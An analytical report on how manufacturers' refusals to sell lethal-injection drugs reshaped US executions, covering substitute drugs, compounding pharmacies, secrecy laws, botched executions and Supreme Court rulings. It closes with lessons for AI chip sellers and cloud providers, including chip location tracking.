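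Oklahoma chose midazolam when it could get neither barbiturate. On 29 April 2014 it gave Clayton Lockett 100 milligrams through a vein in his groin. A doctor declared him unconscious, and the team began injecting the other two drugs. Lockett then writhed, groaned and tried to speak. Officials lowered the blinds, found that the drugs had leaked into the tissue around the vein, and called off the execution after 33 minutes. Lockett died ten minutes later. State investigators mainly blamed the intravenous line, which the team had covered with a sheet. A leak like that could ruin an execution with any drug, so Lockett's death is weaker evidence against midazolam than the publicity suggested. Joseph Wood's execution in Arizona that July is better evidence, because his lines worked. The team gave Wood 15 doses of midazolam and an opioid over nearly two hours, and he gasped for much of that time.

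Oklahoma raised its dose of midazolam fivefold and executed Charles Warner in January 2015, but it injected the wrong drug to stop his heart. It did not execute anyone again until October 2021. Arizona also stopped executions and did not resume them until 2022. Other states kept using midazolam, since the Supreme Court had allowed it in *Glossip v. Gross* (2015).

Most executions now begin with a drug that states adopted after Hospira gave up thiopental. The Death Penalty Information Center's *Execution List 2026* (2026) gives the drugs for the year's first 39 executions, up to 19 November. Florida began 20 of them with etomidate, which it adopted in 2017, and Oklahoma and Alabama began seven with midazolam. No state had used either drug in an execution when Hospira gave up thiopental. The other 12 executions used pentobarbital.

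### Compounding pharmacies

A state that prefers pentobarbital can have a compounding pharmacy make it. This requires a source of the active ingredient and one cooperative pharmacist. Rite-Away made the drug for Texas. According to Prison Legal News, a former pharmacist there told NPR that state employees arrived in unmarked cars and handed over the ingredient in a bag with a photocopied label.

Compounded drugs also expire sooner, so Texas retested old doses and gave them new expiry dates. In January 2023 it had seven doses that were nearly two to more than three years past their original expiry dates, according to prisoners' lawyers quoted by the Texas Tribune (2023). The lawyers called the tests faulty and said that old drugs had caused painful deaths, but the courts did not intervene. By then fewer pharmacies were willing to supply executions, and relabelling the drugs meant Texas had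 to find sellers less often.

Some of the pharmacies that agreed to supply execution drugs had poor records. Lain's *Lethal Injection Then and Now* reports that inspectors found 1,892 regulatory violations at the one that supplied Missouri. Michigan Public's *Unmarked cars and secret orders* (2024) reports that Rite-Away agreed to pay a $275,000 penalty in a federal case over its handling of opioid prescriptions, though it denied liability. Reputable pharmacies would probably refuse first, because they have more to lose if their role comes out, and prisons would be left with the rest. It may also be easier for reporters to uncover a pharmacy that is already in trouble.

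### Imports and false pretences

Other states turned to foreign suppliers. After Britain banned the export of thiopental, Nebraska bought some from Chris Harris, the middleman in India whose vials Naari later asked the state to return. In 2015 Nebraska paid him $54,400 for another order, which never arrived. Texas and Arizona also ordered from him, although the Food and Drug Administration had warned that such imports would break federal law. The federal government had let earlier imports in, but its officers stopped these shipments at the border.

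Prisons in about half a dozen states, by Lain's count, also deceived domestic sellers. An Ohio official emailed colleagues telling them to say "we are the Department of Mental Health" and not to mention corrections. Idaho officials chartered a plane to another state and bought drugs with $15,000 in cash, allegedly in a Walmart car park, though the state calls that detail "absurd and false". Nevada apparently didn't change how it bought drugs after Alvogen's injunction. In 2021 Hikma demanded the return of drugs that it said the state had again bought in knowing violation of Hikma's rights. The drugs expired before anyone took the matter further.

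### Hiding the seller's name

Pharmacies willing to sell the drugs still had to fear publicity, so many states passed laws to keep their identities secret. Georgia passed its law just after its dealings with the London wholesaler became public, and Idaho passed one after the story of the chartered plane came out. In Arkansas, recklessly revealing which company's drugs the state uses is a felony punishable by up to six years in prison.

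A secrecy law helped South Carolina obtain execution drugs again. The state's supply had expired, and it had executed nobody since 2011. The legislature passed the law in 2023, and within months the state had pentobarbital, though officials said finding it had taken more than 1,300 contacts. Executions resumed in September 2024.

Secrecy also weakens the manufacturers' distribution controls, because a company has to identify a distributor before it can punish it. Indiana told a court in 2025 that its pentobarbital came from a drug manufacturer and not a compounding pharmacy, according to Indiana Public Media's *New records show additional Indiana dollars paid* (2026). Both American makers of the drug object to its use in executions. Unless Indiana's supply came from abroad, it had probably got past the controls of a company that had refused to provide it.

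### Indiana's six vials

On 3 October 2026, a month before Jeffrey Weisheit's scheduled execution, Indiana had no drugs for it (Smith, 2026, *Indiana plans to proceed with execution after botched Tennessee attempt*). The six vials it bought for $275,000 arrived on 29 October.

Indiana law keeps the seller secret, but Weisheit's lawyers said they had found the name on an invoice that officials had not fully blacked out. Rahman reports that they identified the seller as Pharmaneek, a pharmacy the state was investigating. They said Indiana had paid Pharmaneek one day after the state pharmacy board ordered the pharmacy to show why it should not close at once. Inspectors had allegedly found unlabelled bottles and expired drugs there. Indiana has not confirmed that Pharmaneek was the supplier. The state's supreme court refused, by three votes to two, to delay the execution. Weisheit was executed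 on 5 November, and witnesses could see him for only three minutes.

Indiana paid about $46,000 a vial, while a hospital would have paid $1,500, based on the lawyers' figure of $9,000 for all six. The state had also paid $275,000 for six vials in April 2025, which suggests that this had become something like a going rate. Later that year it bought what officials called a single dose for $100,000, according to News From The States. Elsewhere, officials have counted $300,000 worth of drugs as one dose, so the price per vial is a more reliable measure.

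Some states spent heavily on drugs they never used. Idaho spent $200,000 from 2023 on drugs that all expired, according to Bedard's *New Documents Reveal Texas Has Spent More Than $775,000 on Lethal Injection* (2025). Indiana burned some of its leftover pentobarbital and poured some into cat litter. Tennessee spent nearly $1.2 million from January 2023, according to reporting by The Tennessean summarised in the Death Penalty Information Center's *Newly Obtained Records Reveal Tennessee Spent $1.2 Million for Lethal Injection Drugs* (2026). The state completed four executions in that time, at about $300,000 each for drugs alone. High prices embarrass officials, but no state appears to have stopped executions because of price alone.

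### Christa Pike

Tennessee's spending did not make its executions reliable. On 21 May 2026 its staff tried to execute Tony Carruthers but could not set up the backup intravenous line that the protocol requires, NewsChannel 5 reported. Governor Bill Lee gave him a one-year reprieve. Lawyers for Christa Pike, whose execution was due in September, warned that the same thing might happen to her. The state replied in court in August that her veins were reliably accessible.

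On 30 September Tennessee gave Pike two doses of pentobarbital. Officials stopped after nearly two hours, when she was still alive, and sent her to hospital in critical condition. Her lawyers believe the drug pooled in her arms without entering her bloodstream (Miller and Mesa, 2026, *Map of States With Most Executions*). If they are right, a manufacturer's own drug would have failed too. The drug may instead have been weak or spoiled, but Tennessee's secrecy makes that hard for outsiders to check. Lee ordered an independent review and halted the state's one remaining execution of the year.

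Other states executed 11 people in the nine weeks after the attempt to execute Pike. The federal government had already restored pentobarbital to its execution protocol in April, siding with specialists who say that a lethal dose makes a prisoner unconscious before the lungs fill with fluid. That decision has had little effect so far, since the government had only three civilian prisoners on death row in October 2025.

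### Nitrogen and the firing squad

Alabama adopted nitrogen because it kept having trouble with injections. Kenneth Smith, the first prisoner it killed with the gas, in January 2024, had survived an attempted injection in 2022. Anthony Boyd's nitrogen execution in 2025 lasted nearly 40 minutes, according to the Death Penalty Information Center's *DPI Year End Report 2025* (2025). Boyd had asked for a firing squad, and the Supreme Court turned him down. Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote that the Court had denied him "the barest form of mercy", as quoted in Davis Vanguard's *Surge in Death Penalty Cases Results in 47 Executions Across 11 States* (2026).

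A firing squad needs nothing that a medical supplier could withhold. South Carolina executed Brad Sigmon by firing squad in March 2025. That month Idaho, whose drugs had expired, passed a law making the firing squad its main method from July 2026. On 5 December 2026 the army executed Nidal Hasan, who had murdered 13 people at Fort Hood in 2009. The U.S. Army's *Army Carries Out Lawful Sentence of Condemned Prisoner Nidal Hasan* (2026) describes a squad of volunteer soldiers with standard rifles. The army already had the rifles and the soldiers, so campaigners had no supplier to approach. Shooting can go wrong too. Lawyers for Mikal Mahdi, whom South Carolina shot in April 2025, said an autopsy showed that the bullets had largely missed his heart.

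Neither method has displaced lethal injection, which states used for all the first 39 executions of 2026. Indiana paid 30 times the hospital price to keep using it. Lain's explanation is that legislators adopted injection because they worried about how executions looked. If so, the drug makers' refusal deprives states of a method that looks like medicine, and some will pay a great deal to keep it.

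### How many executions the shortages prevented

The yearly counts below come from the Death Penalty Information Center's *Facts About the Death Penalty* (2026). The Center's *Executions and Stays 2026* (2026) had listed 40 executions by 3 December, and Hasan's brings the year's total to 41.

| Year | Executions | What else happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 | 98 | Highest count since executions resumed in 1977 |
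| 2010 | 46 | Last full year before Hospira gave up thiopental |
| 2014 | 35 | Lockett and Wood executions |
| 2016 | 20 | Pfizer's announcement |
| 2019 | 22 | Last year before the pandemic |
| 2021 | 11 | Lowest count since 1988 |
| 2024 | 25 | First nitrogen execution |
| 2025 | 47 | Highest count since 2009 |
| 2026 (to 5 December) | 41 | Failed attempt on Pike |

Between 1999 and 2021, the yearly number of executions fell by 87. The refusals cannot have caused the first 52 of that decline, which came before Hospira left the market. Another 11 came after 2019, when the pandemic disrupted prisons and courts. In 2020 and 2021 together, states carried out only 15 executions and the federal government 13. That leaves a fall of 24 between 2010 and 2019 that shortages might explain.

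The refusals probably explain about half of the fall in annual executions between 2010 and 2019. Ohio went from eight executions to none. Its governor, Mike DeWine, will not allow any until legislators adopt another method, according to Death Penalty Focus' *The US is on track to execute more people this year*, and he has postponed all eight executions scheduled for 2026 until 2029. Louisiana accounts for one more, and Oklahoma, which stopped after its trouble with substitute drugs, for three. But executions also fell by eight in Texas, from 17 to 9, although it always had drugs. On this rough count, the refusals explain around 12 of the 24 fewer executions, or a seventh of the total fall since 1999. The count leaves out delays in states that kept executing people, and it assumes that Ohio would otherwise have kept up its pace, which is doubtful.

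The effect was much larger in some states. Death Penalty Focus' *14 people have been executed in eight states so far this year* attributes 15-year gaps in executions in both South Carolina and Louisiana to the lack of drugs, though South Carolina's gap was closer to 13 years. Louisiana resumed executions in 2025, using nitrogen. Indiana, which also struggled to find drugs, executed nobody between December 2009 and December 2024. Some prisoners in these states lived many years longer because of the shortage, but the states had executed few people a year even before it, so these delays barely affected the national total.

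Death sentences have fallen, but much of the effect on executions is still to come. Courts imposed 325 in the peak year of 1986 and 23 in 2025. The median prisoner among the first 39 executed in 2026 had been sentenced 25 years earlier, and 2,024 people were still on death row in October 2025.

Court delays are harder to separate from shortages. Executions dropped to 37 in 2008, when the Supreme Court was considering a challenge to the three-drug protocol, and rose to 52 the next year. This happened before the refusals, so litigation could slow executions without them. But whenever a shortage made a state change its drugs, prisoners could challenge the new protocol, so some of the later court delays were an indirect effect of the refusals.

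The recent rise in executions has more to do with politics than with drug supply. Once a state has a workable drug, the number of executions depends largely on how many its officials want. Florida carried out 19 of the 47 executions in 2025, according to Axios' *America is seeing an uptick in executions* (2026), and 21 of the 41 so far in 2026. Robin Maher, who runs the Death Penalty Information Center, told NPR (New Hampshire Public Radio, 2025) that the national increase was due entirely to Governor Ron DeSantis scheduling a record number. DeSantis has said that the pandemic got in the way earlier in his term. Outside Florida there were 28 executions in 2025 and 20 so far in 2026, close to the national totals of the late 2010s.

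### The one-willing-seller problem

A prison needs only one seller. Suppose there are n possible sellers and each refuses with probability p, independently of the others. The prison is blocked only if they all refuse, and the probability of that is p multiplied by itself n times:

P(blocked) = pⁿ

If each seller is 95 percent likely to refuse, the probability that all ten sellers refuse and the prison can't buy the drug is 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60. With 30 sellers, it is 0.21. To block a prison nine times out of ten when there are 30 sellers, each would have to refuse with a probability of about 99.6 percent. Compounding pharmacies weakened the boycott so much because they increased the number of potential sellers. If South Carolina's 1,300 contacts had all been separate potential sellers, even a 99.9 percent refusal rate would have blocked the state only about a quarter of the time.

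The assumption that sellers decide independently leaves out several factors, some of which make a block more likely and others less. Drug makers faced the same campaigners, investors and European rules, so they tended to refuse together. If all sellers make the same choice, the chance of a block is p, each seller's probability of refusing, however many sellers there are. If their choices are only partly linked, the chance falls in between. Suppose that half the time public pressure makes every seller refuse, and the other half each refuses with probability 0.9. The average refusal rate is still 0.95, but 30 sellers now block the prison with probability 0.52 instead of 0.21. A campaign that moves a whole industry at once therefore achieves more than the formula suggests.

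As sellers drop out, a prison will pay the remaining ones more, which lowers p because somebody who would refuse $9,000 may accept $275,000. Secrecy laws also lower p, because they remove much of the risk to a seller's reputation. Prisons also look for the sellers most likely to agree rather than approaching them at random, and if they fail they can try again the following month.

With very few sellers, the result depends much less on these details. Three sellers that each refuse with probability 0.95 block a buyer about 86 percent of the time, even if they decide independently. But their refusal blocks the buyer only if there is no substitute for what they sell, and states had substitutes.

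### Did the refusals make executions crueller?

Supporters of the death penalty have argued that campaigners drove states from a reliable anaesthetic to worse drugs and so caused the suffering they complain about. This argument has some merit. A state with a steady supply of thiopental would have had little reason to try midazolam, and Wood would probably have died faster. Alabama might have had less reason to turn to nitrogen, although some of its difficulty with injection was in finding veins.

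But lethal injection already had serious problems when the manufacturers' drugs were still available. The Equal Justice Initiative's *Tony Carruthers Suffers Torturous Botched Execution Attempt in Tennessee* notes that Romell Broom survived an attempt in Ohio in 2009. His executioners could not find a usable vein, the same problem that stopped the attempt on Carruthers. A national study that Lain cites found fluid in the lungs in 84 percent of autopsies after lethal injections. Nobody has a good comparison of suffering before and after 2011, and the earlier method used a paralytic that could hide pain from witnesses.

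Lain argues that the trouble over drugs helped the movement against the death penalty by delaying executions and giving prisoners grounds to sue. It also drew attention to a punishment that lethal injection had made easy to ignore, and exposed officials who lied to suppliers and bought from dubious ones. There is good evidence of exposure, since few people would otherwise have heard of the driving school or the carton of propofol, but less evidence that it changed minds. Gallup found support for the death penalty at 49 percent after the attempt on Pike, down from 52 percent a year earlier and the lowest since 1971. A fall of three points is hardly the drop "off a cliff" that Foa described to Newsweek. Lain's claim that lethal injection has brought the death penalty "to its knees" is also hard to reconcile with 47 executions in 2025.

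The refusals probably made some executions worse and prevented or postponed a larger number. Whether someone regrets them may depend on whether they consider only the pain of those who are executed or also the years that prisoners in Ohio and South Carolina gained. Either way, much of the responsibility lies with the states. Ohio used midazolam for several years and then stopped executing people, and any other state that could not get a reliable drug was free to stop too.

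## What the courts did about the shortages

Prisoners cited the Eighth Amendment in asking the courts to halt executions, at least until states found a better method. The Supreme Court rejected their claims in four main cases between 2008 and 2020.

### Baze v. Rees, before the shortages

In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Baze v. Rees* (2008), two Kentucky men, each convicted of a double murder, challenged the three-drug protocol that at least 30 states then used. They accepted that it would kill them humanely if the staff carried it out properly. But they feared that if the staff gave the anesthetic, thiopental, incorrectly, they would suffocate from the paralytic and feel the pain of the potassium chloride. They proposed a single large dose of a barbiturate instead.

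Seven of the nine justices voted against the prisoners but could not agree on a reason. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote for only three of the seven, though later courts have treated his opinion as the controlling one. The prisoners wanted the Court to forbid any "unnecessary risk" of pain. Roberts thought this would let a prisoner win by finding a slightly safer procedure, and would draw judges into scientific disputes they were not equipped to settle. He required prisoners to show a substantial risk of serious harm. A prisoner who argued that the state should have used a different procedure also had to show that it was feasible, readily implemented and significantly less likely to cause severe pain. Justices Clarence Thomas and Antonin Scalia would have forbidden only methods deliberately designed to inflict pain.

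Roberts also gave weight to how common the three-drug protocol was, since a practice that most states accept is hard to call intolerable. No state had tried the one-drug method, which counted against it. The shortages soon made this reasoning look dated, because they led several states to adopt pentobarbital alone, roughly what the Kentucky prisoners had asked for.

### Glossip v. Gross and the missing drugs

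After Clayton Lockett's death in 2014, 21 Oklahoma prisoners sued over the state's use of midazolam, and four of them asked for an order stopping their executions while the case went on. They lost in the lower courts. Oklahoma executed one of the four, Charles Warner, before the U.S. Supreme Court agreed to hear the case. The other three lost there 5–4 in *Glossip v. Gross* (2015).

Justice Samuel Alito wrote in the majority opinion that *Baze* had removed the legal obstacle to lethal injection, but that a "practical obstacle" then appeared because campaigners had put pressure on Hospira, the Italian government and Lundbeck. The trial judge had found that Oklahoma could get neither thiopental nor pentobarbital, and Alito accepted that the state had made a "good-faith effort" to find them.

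He gave two independent reasons for ruling against the prisoners. First, they had not named a "known and available" alternative with a lower risk of pain, which he said every prisoner challenging a method of execution must do. The only alternatives they had offered were thiopental and pentobarbital, which Oklahoma could not buy. Second, they had not shown that midazolam was likely to leave them in pain. The state's expert had testified that 500 milligrams was virtually certain to keep a person unconscious through the other two drugs, and the prisoners' experts admitted they had no scientific proof to the contrary. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, who wrote the main dissent, thought the state expert's testimony was worthless. She wrote that midazolam could certainly make someone unconscious, but the pain of the later drugs might wake them, and the paralytic would stop anyone from noticing.

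Either reason was enough, so the prisoners would have lost even if Oklahoma had been able to buy pentobarbital. The requirement to identify an available alternative has mattered more since then, because it applies to every method. It also made a prisoner's case depend on which drugs prisons could get. In 2009 a prisoner facing midazolam could have pointed to thiopental, which prisons still had. Hospira and Lundbeck had refused to supply executions by 2015, so a prisoner facing the same drug and the same risk of pain then had a weaker case.

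Sotomayor pointed out that Texas and Missouri were still executing people with pentobarbital, but the majority considered whether Oklahoma could obtain the drug. In 2016 a federal appeals court took the same approach in the case of Thomas Arthur, who had asked Alabama to use pentobarbital. A lawyer for the state had approached 29 possible sources, including the corrections departments of four other states, and all had turned her down. That was enough to defeat Arthur's claim. As more sellers refused to supply the state, it became harder for a prisoner to win.

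### Must a lawful punishment have a lawful means?

Alito based the alternative requirement on an argument from *Baze* that because capital punishment is constitutional, there must be a constitutional way to carry it out. Every method involves some risk of pain, so the Constitution cannot require states to eliminate all risk. Alito used the same argument against the dissenters. If states could not return to older methods such as the firing squad, and no drug they could obtain was acceptable, then nobody could be executed and the Court would in effect have abolished the death penalty.

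Sotomayor called this a "flawed syllogism". She argued that a punishment can be constitutional even if every method a state currently has is cruel, and that the state must then wait. "Nothing compels a State to perform an execution," she wrote. She also argued that the majority's reasoning would let Oklahoma burn prisoners at the stake if they could not name a better available method. Alito dismissed this as "outlandish rhetoric" but did not explain what in his rule would prevent such an execution.

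Sotomayor is right on the logic. Flying is legal, but an airline whose planes are all unsafe cannot justify flying them by arguing that there must be some lawful way to fly. Alito's stronger point was the states' familiar objection that companies and campaigners should not decide whether executions continue.

Alito had been blunter at the oral argument in April 2015, where he made his remark about guerrilla warfare and asked whether judges should tolerate it. He said opponents of the death penalty were free to persuade legislatures or ask the Court to overrule its precedents, but were instead making it impossible for states to get drugs that would kill with little or no pain. Scalia also blamed abolitionists for the shortage. Robin Konrad, who represented the prisoners, replied that the reason for a shortage did not affect whether the substitute drug was constitutional. The law firm Wiggin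 and Dana observed that Alito's opinion echoed this exchange when it stressed that drugs were unavailable.

Sotomayor answered in her dissent that the four men had played no part in creating the shortage, and that it was "odd to punish them" for what drug companies had done to distance themselves from executions. She added that the companies' actions were "of course, wholly lawful". She also argued that states would presumably have chosen the substitutes in the first place if they worked better, so judges should examine hurried new protocols more closely. Alito, by contrast, rejected the argument that midazolam was suspect because only four states had used it, partly because such a rule would keep states from adapting when suitable drugs became hard to get.

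SCOTUSblog's commentary on the decision, *A major setback for the antidemocratic war of attrition*, sided with the majority. The ruling allowed Oklahoma to use midazolam but did nothing to restore supplies, so the state still had to find some. Robert Dunham, then director of the Death Penalty Information Center, told Scientific American that "the market has rejected the policy."

### A way round the alternative requirement

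Sotomayor predicted that some prisoners would respond by asking for a firing squad. She cited a study of executions between 1900 and 2010 that counted 7.12 percent of 1,054 lethal injections as botched and none of 34 firing squad executions. The comparison is suggestive but weak, because even if firing squads went wrong as often as injections, there would be about an 8 percent chance of seeing no failures in 34 attempts.

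Russell Bucklew, a Missouri prisoner, asked to be executed with nitrogen instead of an injection of pentobarbital. He had a rare disease that caused blood-filled tumours in his head, neck and throat, and he feared that the injection would leave him choking on his own blood. No state had ever executed anyone with nitrogen. In *Bucklew v. Precythe*, the U.S. Supreme Court (2019) ruled against him by five votes to four.

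Justice Neil Gorsuch found several faults in the proposal. A prisoner must describe an alternative in enough detail to show a court that the state could carry it out fairly easily and quickly. Bucklew had mostly pointed to reports in which other states' officials said that nitrogen needed further study, and he had not shown that it would hurt him less. Missouri also had a legitimate reason not to be the first to try it. ABA Journal's *SCOTUS majority focuses on execution delays in ruling against inmate* quotes a passage in which Gorsuch wrote that the Constitution does not oblige a state to adopt "untried and untested" methods. In the same passage he said that states may not revive archaic cruel punishments, which partly answers Sotomayor's point about burning at the stake.

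The demand for a tested method was hard to meet during the shortages, because makers refused to supply the drugs with the longest record and anything new was untested. But the Court also ruled that a prisoner may propose a method that state law does not authorise. Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote separately to stress this point, which had been uncertain until then, according to Ballotpedia's *Bucklew v. Precythe*. In 2022 the Court made such proposals easier to bring. Michael Nance, a Georgia prisoner, wanted a firing squad, although Georgia law allowed only injection, and five justices let him make the claim in an ordinary civil rights suit.

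This loosened the link between drug supply and prisoners' rights. An analysis of *Bucklew* by the UNC School of Government concluded that a prisoner with better evidence might still win. The concession has helped few prisoners so far. Anthony Boyd's request for a firing squad, for example, failed.

### Barr v. Lee and federal pentobarbital

By July 2020 the federal government had pentobarbital and planned its first executions in 17 years. Hours before the first, a judge in Washington blocked four executions. She found that the drug was very likely to cause extreme pain, and that the prisoners had named two available alternatives that would significantly reduce the risk. Five justices of the U.S. Supreme Court lifted her order overnight in an unsigned three-page opinion, *Barr v. Lee* (2020), and the government executed Daniel Lewis Lee that morning.

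The prisoners' experts said that most people injected with pentobarbital suffer a sudden build-up of fluid in the lungs, which feels like drowning. The government's experts said this happens only after the person is unconscious or dead. The majority did not decide which side was right, but held that the prisoners had not shown enough to justify stopping the executions at the last minute. It noted in the drug's favour that states had used pentobarbital in more than 100 executions "without incident" and that prisoners elsewhere had repeatedly asked for it as a less painful alternative.

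The shortages had badly confused the argument over pentobarbital. The Oklahoma prisoners had asked for the drug when the state could not get it, and now their request counted against prisoners who faced it. A prisoner could consistently argue that pentobarbital was better than midazolam and still cruel. Sotomayor objected mainly to the Court's speed. She wrote that no court had heard the experts tested against each other, and that doing so after the executions would be too late to help these prisoners. According to SCOTUSblog, the Washington court issued three orders against that week's executions, and the Supreme Court lifted them all.

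None of the justices discussed where the government had bought the drug or whether its maker had objected, because the legal dispute was about what pentobarbital does to a prisoner.

### Foreign thiopental and the Food and Drug Administration

Prisoners had more success when they sued over imports. In 1985, in *Heckler v. Chaney*, the Supreme Court refused to make the Food and Drug Administration act against execution drugs, because courts cannot normally review an agency's decision not to enforce the law. When prisons began importing thiopental, the agency claimed the same discretion and let it in. Prisoners in Arizona, California and Tennessee sued, and in July 2013 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., ruled for them in *Cook v. FDA*.

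Under the import law, the agency "shall" refuse entry to a drug that appears to be unapproved or mislabelled, and the judges in *Cook* read "shall" as a command. No foreign thiopental had American approval, so the agency had to keep all of it out. The court did, however, cancel an order that the agency try to recover thiopental already in state prisons, because the states had not been parties to the case. Because of *Cook*, federal officers stopped the shipments that Texas and Arizona ordered in 2015. The ruling is also the clearest case of a court making the shortage worse, although the court was enforcing an ordinary rule about medicines and was not deciding anything about manufacturers' refusals.

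Texas sued to get its thiopental. In May 2019 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, whose opinions bind federal agencies, sided with the states and concluded that the Food and Drug Administration has no authority over drugs intended for lawful executions. The legal definition of a drug is broad enough to cover them, since it includes anything meant to affect the body. But the agency may approve only drugs that are safe and effective for their intended use, and a drug intended to kill cannot be safe. If the agency had authority over execution drugs, it would have to ban them all, which Congress could hardly have wanted while it kept the death penalty. This reasoning applies Alito's argument about lawful means to a statute.

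The opinion does not bind judges, and it could not cancel the court order in *Cook*. In November 2020 the same appeals court held that the federal execution protocol broke drug law by allowing staff to use pentobarbital without a prescription. But the court refused to stop the executions, because the prisoners had not shown that the missing prescription would cause them irreparable harm. Drug law was thus more useful for blocking imports of a drug than for stopping an execution once the government had the drug.

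### Rulings of 2025 and 2026

The Supreme Court has never struck down a method of execution, but in June 2026 it left in place a lower court's ruling against one. On 9 June Emily Marks, the chief federal trial judge in Montgomery, Alabama, ruled that execution with nitrogen was unconstitutional and barred the state from using it on Jeffery Lee. Alabama asked the appeals court to lift her order, but a divided panel refused. Judge Robert Luck dissented, citing the Supreme Court's high bar for such claims and accusing Lee of waiting until the last minute, according to *Thomas, Alito and Gorsuch wanted Alabama execution to proceed* (2026).

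Two days after Marks ruled, the Supreme Court also turned Alabama down, in a single sentence reported in Michigan Public's *Supreme Court prohibits Alabama from using nitrogen gas for execution* (2026). Three justices would have sided with the state. Bloomberg Government's *Alabama Fails in Supreme Court's Newest Emergency Docket Test* (2026) notes that Alabama had asked the justices to quickly undo a lower court's final judgment, which is an unusual request. That may be why it lost. Nobody in the majority gave a reason, so the order is poor evidence that the Court has changed its mind about methods of execution. But if Marks's ruling survives an appeal, Alabama will lose its substitute for injection.

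In 2025 the Indiana Supreme Court set a date for Roy Ward's execution even though Governor Mike Braun had said that the state had no usable drugs. This in effect gave the corrections department a deadline for finding a seller. The Indiana Lawyer's *Indiana Supreme Court sets tentative execution date for death row inmate* reported that Chief Justice Loretta Rush called setting the date an "administrative task" and wrote that other officials would have to work backwards from it.

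Justice Christopher Goff wanted to wait until the department had answered Ward's requests for records. Without the records, he wrote, Ward could not effectively raise constitutional issues and the public could not oversee the process, according to Indiana Capital Chronicle's *Indiana Supreme Court finalizes Oct. 10 execution date for Roy Lee Ward*. His objection exposes a problem with the alternative requirement, which makes a prisoner show which drugs a state can get even though secrecy laws let the state hide who sells them.

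That September the Indiana Supreme Court (2025) unanimously refused to postpone Ward's execution. Ward had argued that another prisoner moved after his injection in May. The justices answered that even if he was right, fleeting movement or discomfort would not violate the Eighth Amendment. A year later, after Jeffrey Weisheit's lawyers had identified the pharmacy, two of the five justices would have paused his execution for ten days to sort out the questions about the drugs, according to *Indiana executes prisoner despite lawyers' concerns over state's lethal drug supplier* (Brooks and Ortiz, 2026). That pause might still have been too short, because the pharmacy's disciplinary hearing had moved to 14 December, according to the lawyers Rahman quotes.

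### Did the Court tolerate the shortages?

The Supreme Court never ordered a company to sell a drug to a prison, but nobody asked the justices to decide whether companies could refuse. Its record therefore doesn't show that it chose to tolerate the shortages. All four cases were between prisoners and government officials. No drug maker was a party, and no state asked the Court to make one sell.

"Tolerated" also leaves out what the Court did to keep executions going, and "worked around" would be more accurate. In *Glossip* the Court treated scarcity as a reason to let states use a drug with a shorter record, rather than as a reason to stop executions, and it left prisoners to bear the extra risk. Alito could fairly say that the requirement that prisoners identify an alternative came from *Baze*, which was decided before the shortages, but he broadened it. Roberts had been answering prisoners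 who based their case on a comparison with another method, and Alito applied his words to every challenge to a method of execution.

Sotomayor came closer than any other justice in these cases to addressing whether suppliers could legally refuse when she called the refusals "wholly lawful." Three colleagues joined her dissent, and Alito did not contradict her, even though he plainly disliked the campaign. This suggests that some justices found the point obvious and others found it irrelevant. But her remark was a passing comment in a dissent, so a chip company could not rely on it in court.

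An AI developer also could not claim that *Glossip* entitles it to a supplier. The argument that a lawful activity must have a lawful means would help the developer very little. Scalia based his defence of capital punishment on the text of the Constitution, which mentions capital crimes but not training AI models. Even for executions, the Court used the argument only to decide what a state could do with the drugs it had, and did not require anyone to provide them.

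The Court's willingness to accept a worse substitute when the better one is unavailable might carry over to AI. Suppose a law required developers to test dangerous models in highly secure data centres, and the owners of those data centres refused one developer. That developer might ask a judge for permission to use a less secure one. The judge would probably be less generous to a company than the justices were to Oklahoma, because the justices were deferring to an elected government's choice of punishment. Still, a supplier that refuses for safety reasons should consider whether the buyer will get permission to do the same thing less safely.

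In *Cook*, prisoners, rather than the government or the drug makers, forced the agency to enforce its own import rules. Outsiders who want to block chip exports would find this hard to repeat, because Congress has exempted most decisions under the main US export control law from the kind of judicial review that the prisoners used.

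## What chip sellers, cloud companies and model hosts can see and shut off

A supplier can refuse a particular use only if it knows who is using its product and for what, and has some way to stop them. Drug makers had little knowledge or control once a vial had left the warehouse, which is why Fresenius waited about a year for Missouri to return one carton. A chip seller is in much the same position. Cloud companies and some model hosts can see and stop far more because their customers depend on them every day.

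### Chips after the sale

A chip designer can see who places an order and how large it is, but it may not know who ends up with the chips if they go through a reseller. After delivery it sees very little. Egan and Heim point out in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* that nobody can take back a chip after export or control what it does. They see no strategic threat in a Chinese buyer with a handful of advanced chips, but chips from many small purchases can end up in one large cluster. A seller that examines each order separately could miss this.

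A chip seller can refuse a developer's next order. The developer can keep using its old chips, so the refusal takes effect over years, as rivals move to faster hardware. The seller can also stop honouring warranties and providing software updates. In a cluster of tens of thousands of accelerators, some are always failing, and without replacements the cluster would slowly shrink. Losing updates would probably matter less at first, because the installed software would still work. Neither measure would stop a training run that had already begun.

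### Checking where a chip is

Chip sellers could also learn where their products have gone, which Hospira said it could not do with thiopental. Smuggling has created the pressure for them to do so. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged at a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026 that computers containing the company's chips are reaching China illegally.

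The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in May 2025, would have the US Commerce Department set rules for tracking advanced AI chips after export, either by locating them or by monitoring inventories, Faisal reports. The draft allows facility inspections, company statements, or signals from the chip, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Signals are the strictest option because inspections are slow and a company that smuggles chips may also lie about them.

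One way to make such signals hard to fake is to time them. A server in a known place sends the chip a message, and the chip answers with a digital signature that no other chip can produce. Nothing travels faster than light, so if the answer takes t seconds to come back, the chip's distance d from the server cannot exceed

d = c × t / 2

where c, the speed of light, is about 300,000 kilometres a second. An answer within ten milliseconds puts the chip no more than 1,500 kilometres away. A smuggler could delay the answer to make the chip look more distant, but could not make it look closer.

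The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and cosponsor, has said that Nvidia representatives told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this." They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when MIT Technology Review asked about Foster's account. The company's later conduct suggests that at least some tracking is practical. On 30 November it announced that neoclouds outside the United States would have to adopt its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors for US government audits. Like Lundbeck's order form, this requirement is a contractual condition set by the seller, but the software keeps working after delivery.

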